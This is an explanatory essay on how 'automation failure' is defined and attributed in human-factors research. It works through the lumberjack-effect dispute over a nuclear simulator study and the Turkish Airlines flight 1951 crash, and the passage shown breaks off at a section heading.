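# Automation failure: whether it can be defined and attributed consistently, and whether an imperfect taxonomy is still useful

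## What "automation failure" can mean and why the definition is disputed

Automation failure is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers use it for occasions when a machine or program that does a job in place of a person does it badly or stops doing it. After an accident, people often disagree about whether a particular event counts as an automation failure. Some of that disagreement is about the facts, but much of it remains even when everyone accepts the same facts, because people mean different things by "automation" and by "failure".

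Suppose an airliner is climbing on autopilot when ice blocks the tube that measures airspeed. The reading starts to drop, although the aircraft is flying as fast as before. The autopilot is set to hold a chosen speed, so it lowers the nose to regain it, and the aircraft begins to descend. The pilot is studying the weather ahead and takes over only after twenty seconds. The recovery is rough, and a cabin attendant breaks an ankle. The sensor gave a false reading, the autopilot responded to it as its designers intended, and the pilot, who is the operator here (the person who uses or supervises the automation), reacted late. Earlier, someone at the manufacturer had judged that one airspeed reading was enough to act on, and someone at the airline had decided how much practice pilots get with false readings. It is unclear what failed, and whether it was the automation.

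### Definitions of automation

Definitions of automation have multiplied since the 1950s. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a MITRE review, starts with Warren's 1956 definition, in which machines replace people or control other machines. By 1980, Smith and Dieterly were complaining that every definition depended on the system its author had in mind. Gawron credits Billings with the definition that won wide acceptance in 1991, "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention". This fits a cockpit only loosely, since pilots and computers share most of the work. Gawron also reproduces a ten-level scale of automation, which ranges from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

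Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sorts definitions of automation into three kinds and explains how each is useful. Some people define automation by its technology, for instance to separate machines that follow fixed mechanisms from machines that learn. This helps them describe technical progress and the worries that come with it. Others define it as a device that can work without continuous input from an operator, which helps explain why automation causes different problems in a workplace than other tools do. Still others define it as a machine performing a function that a person could conceivably perform. This definition focuses on the relationship between people and machines, including what people expect of a machine relative to themselves.

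The choice of definition affects which parts of the iced-up aircraft count as automation. The autopilot counts by comparison with a person, because a pilot can hold a speed by hand. The airspeed tube works without anyone's input, so it might qualify by its independence. But no pilot could measure airspeed unaided, so by comparison with a person the tube looks like an instrument that the automation relies on. Chiou notes that scholars who study the effects of technology on people may prefer the comparison with a person because it stays usable as technology advances. It covers both an old autopilot and a modern AI agent, which makes it the most convenient definition for comparing accidents decades apart.

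### Failure as an unmet standard

According to Chiou, automation failure is generally understood to mean that a system including automation does not perform to a widely accepted standard or expectation. She later sets a higher threshold, writing that failure implies a standard "drastically unmet". An autopilot that drifts slightly outside its permitted altitude band has missed a standard, but few people would call the miss drastic. Chiou is mainly concerned with applying any such definition, and she points out that it leaves open what belongs to the system, who sets the standard, and who judges whether the system met it.

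The system boundary determines which sensors, software, people and organisations count as part of the automation. The ice broke part of the automation if the boundary includes the sensor, but not if it includes only the autopilot's software. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) concede in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that, on a technical view, sensors may not be part of the automation proper. But they argue that operators care about the function, so any fault that takes away the automation's support looks to them like a failure of the automation. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (2024), would draw the boundary much more widely. In her view, most automation that people now work with is embedded in a sociotechnical system, meaning the machines, people, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome. It is hard to isolate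 one component of such a system as the place where things went wrong.

In engineering, a system's requirements set the standard for failure. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. Her example is a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Without requirements, stated or assumed, there can be no failure. By this standard, the autopilot on the invented flight did not fail, provided that it was specified to rely on the reading. Van Paassen and colleagues use a more demanding standard. They say that working automation fails when it does not provide its intended function, and also when it prevents operators from achieving their assigned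 goals. By that second criterion the autopilot failed, because it took the aircraft down when the pilot wanted to climb.

Even with an agreed standard, someone has to judge whether the automation failed. Chiou mentions an organisation's own evaluators, the courts and society at large as possible judges. Operators could also judge, since they were there, but their reports depend on what they believe about the machine. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues (2021) in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In some runs, part of a display failed, and the participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. In other runs, a confederate played an autonomous team member that made mistakes such as misunderstanding a request. The participants badgered it to act, and in many cases they gave up and moved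 on to the next target. Some said that they must be at fault themselves, because the artificial intelligence ought to know the task better than newcomers did, and an operator who reasons this way would not report a machine failure.

### The narrow and the broad definition

Under the narrow definition, automation fails only when the automated function itself is lost or gives wrong output. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), apply this definition to a computerised system that guides control-room operators through procedures. They write that this system would fail if it suddenly became unavailable or made errors, such as suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical state of the plant. A fault in the plant equipment is a different event, and operators may respond to it differently because the system can still help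 them. On the invented flight, the autopilot stayed available and processed its input correctly, so the automation did not fail if the sensor is not counted as part of it.

Under the broad definition, automation fails whenever it behaves in a way the operator did not expect. Broken hardware, software bugs and conditions the system was not designed for all count if they surprise the operator. Automation that performs just as its designer intended also counts if the operator expected something else, perhaps because of a wrong setting or a mistaken idea of how the system works. The definition is this broad because the operator faces much the same problem in all of these cases, which is to notice and respond to something unforeseen. The pilot did not expect a descent, so the automation failed under this definition, regardless of where the boundary is drawn or what the specification required.

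### Broken parts and bad interactions

People arguing about the invented flight tend to look for a broken part, and there is one, the iced tube. Many accidents have no broken part. *Engineering a Safer World* separates component failure accidents, in which one or more parts stop meeting their requirements, from component interaction accidents, in which every part may meet its requirements but the combination is still dangerous.

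The book's example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. This noise was expected, and the legs were working properly. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the descent engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the system's designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

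Component failures and design errors call for different kinds of prevention. Engineers usually treat component failures as random, and a spare part is a sensible defence against random faults. A design error in how parts interact is not random, and better or additional parts will not remove it and can cause further problems. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) cites an experimental NASA aircraft that had two versions of its computer control system to guard against software errors. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the extra system that managed the duplication, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

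Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. A chemical plant that consistently makes its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

Chiou questions whether a bad interaction between sound parts is an *automation* failure. Hospitals combine many monitoring devices, each with its own alarm. Staff who hear alarms all day can develop alarm fatigue, which may lead to medical errors. She asks whether it is useful to say that the automation failed if every monitor works to an exacting standard. Under the narrow definition, the answer is fairly clearly no if each monitor is considered separately, but it is less clear if the whole ward is treated as one system.

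### Defining, measuring and blaming

Some apparent disagreements about a definition are really about measurement. Chiou writes that defining a concept means describing its nature or scope, while operationalising it means making it observable and measurable in a particular setting. She compares automation failure with trust in automation. Trust has had a robust definition since 2004, when Lee and See described it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation where that person is vulnerable. Researchers have still developed dozens of instruments for measuring it. One uses nine criteria from the standards that American intelligence agencies apply to human analysts. It had little grounding in social science but correlated surprisingly well with the accepted instruments.

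Automation failure has the same gap between concept and measure. To test how people respond to failure, an experimenter has to create a specific event, such as switching off a decision aid or feeding it false data, so two laboratories could use the same definition and still study different events.

Finding a cause is also a different job from assigning blame, though both can end in the same sentence ("the pilot failed to..."). Leveson's 2004 paper uses the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked for clearance to fly the approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo. He then typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was navigating the aircraft. The computer needed the full word ROZO. The letter R belonged to another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these two events. Leveson lists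 seven ways to explain the step from one to the other:

- the captain entered the waypoint without the normal check by the other pilot;
- the pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path;
- the approach chart identified the beacon by R and the computer did not;
- the computer gave no feedback that the first beacon on its list was not the closest;
- the airline had not warned or trained its crews adequately about duplicate identifiers;
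- the company that supplied both the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines how they differed;
- no worldwide standard governed such databases.

Each of these, she argues, is logically a full explanation of the sequence, and choosing only one may reveal more about the person choosing than about the accident. The search for earlier causes also has no natural end. Investigators who want someone to blame often stop when they reach a suitable person, while those who want to prevent the next crash have reason to continue. Leveson examined reports on aerospace accidents involving software and found that in most cases the investigators had stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators.

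Chiou worries that labels can influence where an inquiry stops. Calling an accident an "automation failure" invites investigators to examine how engineers developed and tested the technology, while attributing it to "human performance" invites them to examine the operator's training and responsibility. Neither label readily leads them to a company or regulator that knew about a problem and didn't fix it. Chiou does see merit in the term "automation failure", because it presumes that machines are fallible and so counters the habit of treating the operator as the weakest link. Attribution, the assigning of a failure to the machine, the operator or the wider system, can therefore be a causal claim or a verdict, and it helps to know which a speaker means.

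Finally, agreement between coders can be mistaken for correctness. Suppose that investigators label an accident "pilot error" whenever a pilot touched the controls in the final minute. Independent coders would give nearly every report the same label, and this high inter-rater agreement would make the label reliable. But the label would lack validity, meaning that it would not capture what it claims to capture, because it would reveal almost nothing about why aircraft crash. Disagreement is more informative, since if two coders put the same accident into mutually exclusive categories, at least one of them is wrong. A doctor can sometimes check a diagnosis against a tissue sample, but accident researchers have no equivalent check, so they can measure agreement far more easily than correctness.

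### How the present debate arose

The current dispute over the definition began when Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control-room work, tested operators in a nuclear plant simulator and concluded that a well-known prediction about automation failure did not hold there. Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the event in the simulator had not been an automation failure, so the experiment had not properly tested the prediction.

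In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024, published online in 2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have explained the concept so little that nobody is sure which failures are suitable for testing predictions about human performance. They also argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad for this purpose. According to Cooke's summary, a definition that counts only failures of the support system itself leaves out cases in which automation worked as designed on false data from another part, as on the invented flight, while one that counts every human misconception about the automation includes too much. Skraaning and Jamieson review three aviation events that challenge the narrow definition. They then propose a taxonomy, a set of named categories for sorting cases, that covers automation failures together with other difficulties that automation causes for people.

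The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published fifteen commentaries on the article and a rejoinder by its authors. Cooke wants to widen the subject to the whole sociotechnical system. Van Paassen and colleagues offer a second classification, meant to help designers. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), sees some value in thinking about forms of failure but argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how displays convey what the automation is doing. This includes both cases where the automation fails and cases where it performs as designed but a safety event still follows.

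Chiou doubts that safety science needs a classification of automation failures to make progress. She also accepts some ambiguity in the term, partly because readers can usually infer the intended sense from context, an idea she links to the philosopher Paul Grice. Still, she thinks a taxonomy could help people who test systems before and during use by giving them a shared place to collect known problems, even if they sort some of them imprecisely or wrongly. Skraaning and Jamieson instead intended their taxonomy for researchers who design experiments. In their rejoinder, they revised it in response to the commentaries and acknowledged that the contributors agreed very little on the purpose of describing automation failures.

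## A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator: did the automation fail?

Jamieson and Skraaning set out to test the lumberjack effect in their simulator. This prediction, named after the saying that the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls, is that more automation helps people more while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Testing the second half requires an automation failure, so whether the experiment tested it depends on what counts as an automation failure.

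### The lumberjack effect

Researchers rank systems by their degree of automation, which combines the stage of work the machine takes over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out) with how much of that stage it does. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates both scales with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. An aid that only describes the traffic can display every nearby aircraft or do more of the work by picking out the most likely threat. An aid that helps with the decision can offer options, such as climbing or turning left, or it can choose the climb and sometimes carry it out. Choosing the climb is clearly more automation than displaying every aircraft, but some mixed cases can't be ranked, such as picking out one threat compared with offering several options.

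Wickens also describes an experiment that shows the effect clearly. Participants moved a simulated NASA robotic arm by hand, by following a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. They practised for several hours with faultless automation and then completed six trials in which it worked correctly. On the seventh trial the automation received wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy on the first six trials and the worst results on the seventh.

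His explanation is that people stop monitoring a machine that has been reliable, understand less about a process they no longer control, and lose manual skill. The first two are losses of situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening in the aircraft or plant.

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for this pattern in 18 earlier studies. They ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with the results. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance. It was −0.34 for performance after a complete breakdown, when operators had to take the task back, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload tended to fall as automation increased. Wickens calls the effect on situation awareness weak but statistically significant.

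Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of those 18 studies used participants who weren't students, and that one of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They accept that the effect may hold for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours, but doubt that it carries over to complex work done by professionals. The four studies gave little sign that it does. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of professional operators in the data. Endsley reads the same evidence more favourably. She notes that three of the four studies showed trends in the predicted direction, although none was statistically significant (p = .07 to .16) and two of them had very few participants.

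### Eight crews and a valve that would not close

To supply the missing evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reanalysed a 2002 experiment from the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. The experiment was not designed to test the lumberjack effect. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. A computerised procedure system helped them through the steps of a task. Each crew worked under four degrees of automation, one of them manual, with a different version of the scenario each time.

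Every version began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that each relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close a second valve, the block valve, on the same line. Next, a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or a pump trip, triggered the relief system, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid drop in temperature and a loss of coolant. The reactor then shut down automatically, which triggered the relief system again and exposed the same fault a third time.

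Response time, task performance and workload did not differ reliably between the four conditions, although the lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would handle the fault worse. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. This trend was statistically significant (p = .01) and accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores.

The operators' own ratings, by contrast, were what a supporter of the lumberjack effect would expect. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that as the degree of automation increased, operators gave markedly worse ratings for how well they cooperated with it and how far they felt "out of the loop", meaning cut off from what the system was doing.

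### The valve or the procedure system

Wickens and colleagues published five objections, and only the first depends on how automation failure is defined. Under their narrow definition, the valve failed and the procedure system did not. They also find it plausible that a working fault-management aid would help a crew more if it did more of the work. On this view, the absence of a performance loss is unsurprising and gives no reason to doubt the theory.

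This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the stuck valve's effect on the procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning later explained that the relief valves were supposed to close when the procedure system sent a reset signal. One stayed open, so the conditions for the next step were not met and the system could not proceed. The crew therefore lost some of its support, even though the software was right to stop. Wickens and colleagues list sudden unavailability as one way for the system to fail, and it is unclear why this halt should not qualify. Perhaps the best answer is that a correct halt draws the crew's attention to the fault, whereas a crash or a wrong recommendation does not.

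Endsley accepts the other four objections but rejects this one, because she thinks the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. Her position is somewhat persuasive because she otherwise defends the lumberjack effect and faults Skraaning and Jamieson's later taxonomy for mixing causes with effects.

The proposed explanation for the effect is also a reason to count the stuck valve as an automation failure. Wickens says that the more automation people have, the less they look at the process it supports. If so, a crew that lets the procedure system run the valve test should be slower to understand a stuck valve, whichever component is to blame. The procedure system could still offset this by pointing the crew towards the fault. The two influences might then cancel out, and the experiment could not separate them.

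The table sets out what follows from each way of defining failure.

| Definition | Did the automation fail? | Was this a test of the lumberjack effect? | What does the lack of a performance loss show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, judged by the software's own output | No. It stopped correctly. | No | More automation did not visibly hurt crews facing a plant fault. The theory is untouched. |
| Narrow, judged by the support the crew received | Yes. The system could not continue. | Yes | It is evidence against the theory, as far as eight crews can provide it. |
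| Broad, judged by what the operator expected | Yes, if the halt surprised the crew. This is less likely by the fourth scenario. | Yes, at least early on | It is evidence against the theory, but repetition of the fault weakens it. |

The last row reflects Endsley's view that the fault was highly unlikely to surprise anyone after the first scenario, because every scenario contained a stuck relief valve. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews never settled into a routine. Some found the block valve solution, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the scenario. This shows that the task remained difficult, but a crew can expect a fault and still struggle to deal with it. Under the broad definition, the same stuck valve could therefore count as an automation failure on a crew's first run but not on its last.

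### Measurement and statistical power

Even if the stuck valve counts as an automation failure, the experiment still has to have measured the right things in enough people. The other four objections are about whether it did, and they do not depend on any definition of failure.

The most serious objection is to how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters, such as temperatures or pressures, had been to the way it developed. The researchers scored each rating by whether it agreed with plant experts' judgement. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that, by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had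 not understood when it mattered.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the usual alternative, freezing the simulation to ask questions, would have disrupted realistic work. They had wanted a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure that had agreed moderately well with an established questionnaire in two studies. They add that the stuck valve recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were not trying to remember an isolated event. They also find the criticism inconsistent, since the 2014 meta-analysis accepted indirect signs of situation awareness, such as certain errors. These are fair points about their choice of measure, but they do not show that it captured moment-to-moment awareness of the valve's position. The rise in situation awareness is therefore weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it appears from the statistics.

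Wickens and colleagues also think that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance. A small study can easily miss a real difference, and Jamieson and Skraaning had drawn a conclusion from finding none. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they conceded that the study may have been somewhat weak in this respect and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The differences were again not significant (p = .78 for response time and p = .70 for task performance). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the degree of automation had no effect, so differences of this size would be common even without an effect.

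They put the statistical power of the larger analysis at 0.94, which means a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This largely answers the complaint about numbers. The analysis could still have missed a smaller effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves suspect that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

The remaining objections are about the operators' ratings and the lack of a comparison with routine work. Wickens and colleagues ask why anyone would collect the operators' opinions and then discount them. Jamieson and Skraaning say that the lumberjack model makes no prediction about how operators perceive their cooperation with automation, and that the poor ratings might come from unfamiliarity or a dislike of automation. That is possible, but experienced operators who feel cut off from a system may also have noticed a risk that eight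 crews' performance did not reveal, so I would not set their ratings aside on this evidence.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation improved it. An earlier experiment in a French simulator fills part of this gap. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient in that experiment, while the degree of automation had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. However, the participants were mostly engineers, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

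### Whether the definition shields the theory

Wickens and colleagues raised their first objection after the result was known, so readers may suspect that they chose a definition to protect the theory. A theory cannot be refuted if its supporters can reclassify every unfavourable case. But the timing alone does not prove that they chose the definition for this reason. The 2014 meta-analysis had already defined failure performance as performance after the automation broke down completely. The stuck valve differs from such a breakdown, and a critic could have pointed this out before seeing any data.

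However, Wickens has used a much wider definition elsewhere, which comes from a 2017 article he wrote with Sebok. His *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence* gives "the hydraulic valve stuck" as an example of an automation failure. The relief valve in the simulator was also supposed to respond to a command, in its case from the procedure system. This weakens the possible objection that a hydraulic valve in an aircraft carries out the automation's commands, while a relief valve belongs to the plant.

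His NASA lecture cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case where people could not cope when automation failed. A relief valve stuck open, and a light in the control room led operators to believe it had closed. If a stuck relief valve is the wrong kind of event to use as evidence against the lumberjack effect, Three Mile Island is doubtful evidence for that effect.

A more consistent version of the narrow definition would count a case as automation failure if the automation gave the operator bad guidance. It would include the robotic arm, since the orange line pointed at the table, even though the autopilot accurately followed its coordinates. It would exclude the simulator, where the procedure system gave no wrong advice. Three Mile Island would count only if the misleading light was part of the automation. Someone who holds this version can keep the first objection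 only if they drop any supporting evidence that does not fit the definition.

Endsley defends the theory differently, arguing that more automation raises the probability of trouble without guaranteeing it, so a few contrary studies cannot overturn the theory. She suggests that the effect may not have appeared in the simulator because the crews had no competing tasks, or because the displays made the automation easy to follow. Jamieson and Skraaning dispute the first explanation because their crews had to deal with several problems at once. They also say that the lumberjack model predicts an effect of automation in general, and that its supporters should either demonstrate that effect in realistic settings or modify the model.

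I think Endsley is right that one null result cannot refute a claim about probabilities. But such a claim is testable only if its supporters say in advance how large the effect should be and when it should appear. Otherwise, they can attribute every null result to some helpful feature of the setting.

A future experiment could avoid most of this dispute. The same crews could face a stuck valve in one scenario and a wrong recommendation from the procedure system in another, with routine runs for comparison. If both sides agreed beforehand on which events counted as automation failures, neither could change the definition afterwards.

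### Caldwell's case against both definitions

Caldwell, whose work concerns spaceflight operations, thinks the narrow and broad definitions are both unsound whatever the data show. He thinks both are vulnerable to logical disconfirmation, in which an explanation turns out to be inconsistent. He considers this potentially much stronger than empirical disconfirmation, in which observations go against a hypothesis.

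Caldwell argues against the broad definition with the example of a student pilot who does not understand how the autopilot works, or who confuses a rate of descent with an angle of descent. The aircraft does something the student did not expect, so by the broad definition the autopilot has failed. Caldwell finds this absurd because learning largely consists of correcting such misunderstandings, and a machine should not become less faulty because its user has learned how it works. Experienced pilots can make the same kind of mistake when they bring habits from an older system to a new one, which psychologists call negative transfer of training.

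The example does not quite reveal a contradiction, because "unexpected" always means unexpected by someone, and a researcher could consistently use "automation failure" for any event that surprises an operator. But the term would then no longer identify a fault in the machine. This usage also creates a problem for the lumberjack effect. According to the theory, more automation leaves operators with a poorer understanding of what is happening, which is why they respond badly to failures. If a failure can consist in the operator's poor understanding, part of the theory becomes true by definition, because an experimenter would be selecting moments when operators were confused and then finding that they performed badly.

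His argument against the narrow definition is less convincing. He says the definition separates a task from the features that support it, such as displays and decision options. On the ten-level scale of automation introduced earlier, nearly every level involves some exchange between the person and the machine. The automation could be the whole system only at the tenth level, where the machine acts without any human input, so he concludes that the narrow definition makes sense only there.

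However, people can identify failures of support without removing the human from the task. An air traffic controller can receive advice that would steer an aircraft into another one, and the advice is wrong even though the controller is free to reject it. In one experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience received exactly this kind of bad advice after a period of reliable help, and their performance fell sharply on the first failure. The narrow definition handles the case easily. (The experiment did not compare failures at different degrees of automation, so it is only partial support for the lumberjack effect.)

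Caldwell's argument is stronger against a rigid boundary between an aid and the equipment around it. The procedure system could not continue until the relief valve closed, so its usefulness depended on a part that Wickens and colleagues treated as separate from it.

Caldwell would rather study how the whole system fails, using a method from aerospace engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a system could fail and estimate how probable each is, how severe it would be, and how likely someone is to detect it in time. The likelihood of detection is the hardest to estimate, and he thinks simulator studies could help. Data on how quickly eight professional crews recognised a stuck relief valve would be useful for this whether or not anyone called the fault an automation failure.

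## Turkish Airlines flight 1951: one crash under five definitions

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. While the simulator dispute was about one stuck valve and one piece of software, this crash involved a sensor that gave the wrong height, two automatic systems that worked against each other, and three pilots who noticed the result too late. Investigators could read both flight recorders, so there is little doubt about what the machines did in the last two minutes. People who disagree about whether the automation failed mostly disagree about what "failure" means.

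### The last two minutes

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) starts the sequence of events with the left radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The 737-800 has one on each side, and each marks its readings as usable or unusable. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, uses the left altimeter and switches to the right one only if the left marks its reading as unusable. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, so the right autopilot, which used the right altimeter, was on.

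During the approach, the left radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as usable, although the aircraft was at 2,000 feet. When the crew selected a descent, the autothrottle entered "retard flare", a mode that closes the throttles just before the wheels touch the runway. The conditions for this mode include partly extended flaps, which the aircraft had, and a radio height below 27 feet, which the false reading satisfied. The thrust levers moved to idle, and RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays.

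Idle thrust did not look wrong at that point. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway. To reach the beam from above, the aircraft had to descend steeply and slow down, which takes very little thrust. For about 75 seconds the automation seemed to be doing what the crew wanted. The rest happened quickly:

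- **10:25:23, about 750 feet.** The speed fell below the 144 knots that the crew had selected. The thrust stayed at idle, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the glide path.
- **10:25:38.** The box around the speed reading turned amber and began to flash.
- **10:25:47, 460 feet.** The control columns vibrated to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift. The first officer, most probably, pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain took over, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle.
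- **10:25:50.** One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle.
- **10:25:56.** The levers went fully forward. The aircraft had already stalled, and it hit the ground about six seconds later.

Recovery from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude, and the aircraft had at most 450. Simulator tests showed that full thrust at the first vibration would have saved it.

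This was a training flight, with the captain teaching and a third pilot watching for anything the other two missed. The late turn had delayed the landing checklist, so the captain and first officer were still working through it as the speed fell, while the third pilot was passing a message to the cabin. The airline's rules required the captain to abandon the landing at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet properly set up for it.

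### What Boeing and the airlines knew

Turkish Airlines had complained to Boeing about negative and fluctuating radio height readings since 2001. Other airlines had the same trouble, and the airlines treated it as a technical problem rather than a danger. Between January 2008 and the crash, Turkish Airlines recorded 235 altimeter faults on its 52 aircraft of this type, and its technicians mostly responded by swapping antennas and computers.

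Pilots reported only a small share of the events. Data from the accident aircraft showed 148 wrong height readings in 1,143 flights. On two of its last flights before the crash, the autothrottle also entered the landing mode too early. Neither crew reported this, because they could not reproduce the problem on the ground or it did not recur on the return flight.

Boeing knew about the effect on the autothrottle. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which the mode had engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided this was not a safety problem, because it thought the event was very unlikely below 500 feet and believed pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. That year it also told airlines not to use the associated autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure, but there was no equivalent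 instruction for an altimeter that malfunctioned in flight.

The crew had little chance of understanding the fault. No manual or training course explained that the autothrottle depended on the left radio altimeter, and the documentation gave the impression that a fault in that altimeter would not matter while the right-hand autopilot was on. The third pilot mentioned a radio altimeter failure during the approach, and the captain acknowledged it. According to the Dutch Safety Board, nobody could have expected the crew to work out from this what the autothrottle would do.

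### The narrow definition

The narrow definition counts only lost or wrong output from the automation itself. The Dutch Safety Board tested the type of autothrottle on the aircraft and found that it responded to the altimeter's readings "as designed and as intended to function". The autopilot also worked correctly, holding the glide path until the aircraft was about to stall. If the automation includes only the autothrottle and autopilot, it did not fail, and the failure was in the left altimeter, which gave a wrong height.

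Thales, which made the altimeter's computer, and the French accident investigation agency BEA objected when the Board called −8 feet an erroneous value. The value was within the computer's valid range of −20 to 2,500 feet, and the signal the computer received met the technical requirements. Thales suspected direct coupling, in which the signal passes from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground. In that case, the computer would have correctly processed a misleading signal. BEA also argued that any system using the height ought to check it against another source. The Board answered that it had found no requirement to do so. It kept the word "erroneous", which it defined as not matching the aircraft's actual height.

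The narrow definition is therefore hard to apply one component at a time. The autothrottle and the autopilot behaved correctly, and the altimeter's computer arguably did too. That leaves the antennas, the cables and how they fitted together, and tests found no single cause there. Manufacturers had certified each of these parts separately, and the calculation of the altimeter's failure rate had ignored possible interactions between them. The crash may have been one of Leveson's component interaction accidents, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

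The Board found that a newer Rockwell Collins autothrottle on the same aircraft type could enter the landing mode on readings that the altimeter had marked as unusable, which its designers had not intended. A crash caused by that flaw would count as an automation failure even if the system were defined as the autothrottle alone. Engineers need to distinguish such a crash from one in which the autothrottle worked as designed, because the first calls for a correction to the program and the second for a different design. The distinction is much less useful to someone studying how pilots respond, because the pilots would see the same idle thrust and falling speed in either case.

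### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable computing use a more detailed vocabulary, whose standard source is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until circumstances activate it. One component's failure can act as a fault in whatever depends on it, so faults, errors and failures can form a chain.

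On flight 1951, the chain began with an unknown fault in the left altimeter system. The fault produced an error, a wrong height in the computer's memory, and then a failure, when the altimeter sent that height out. The failure was silent because the altimeter marked the reading as usable. For the autothrottle, the reading was an external fault. It led to a new error, landing mode at 2,000 feet, and then a new failure, when the autothrottle didn't provide the thrust the aircraft needed. The idle thrust contributed to the stall.

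This removes much of the dispute over where the automation's boundary lies. Placing the altimeter outside the automation only relabels its reading from an internal fault to an external one. The reading is still part of the causal chain, and whether the autothrottle also failed is still an open question.

Avizienis and colleagues say a service can fail either because the system does not comply with its functional specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. The autothrottle complied with its specification, but its purpose on an approach is to hold the selected speed until the landing, and the specification allowed it to stop doing so early because of one unchecked height reading. It therefore failed through an inadequate specification. Under Leveson's definition, a component that meets its requirements has not failed, so the autothrottle did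 not fail. Even safety engineers do not share a single definition.

Evidence that the specification was inadequate existed before the crash. This matters because someone can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented an accident, so hindsight alone would add a failure of specification to nearly every one. Boeing had discussed the two early activations in 2004, and the Dutch Safety Board argues that their consequences and the "unsafe autothrottle design" should have led Boeing to recognise a safety problem then. From 2006, new aircraft had software that allowed the landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet, but about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. The new software shows that a better specification was feasible, although tests showed that it could not always prevent the unwanted mode.

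The phrase "judged or supposed cause" allows for Leveson's point that investigators stop tracing causes at different places. One could name the antennas as the fault, another the autothrottle's logic, and a third Boeing's decision in 2004, even if all three accepted the same chain of events.

### Loss of support to the operator

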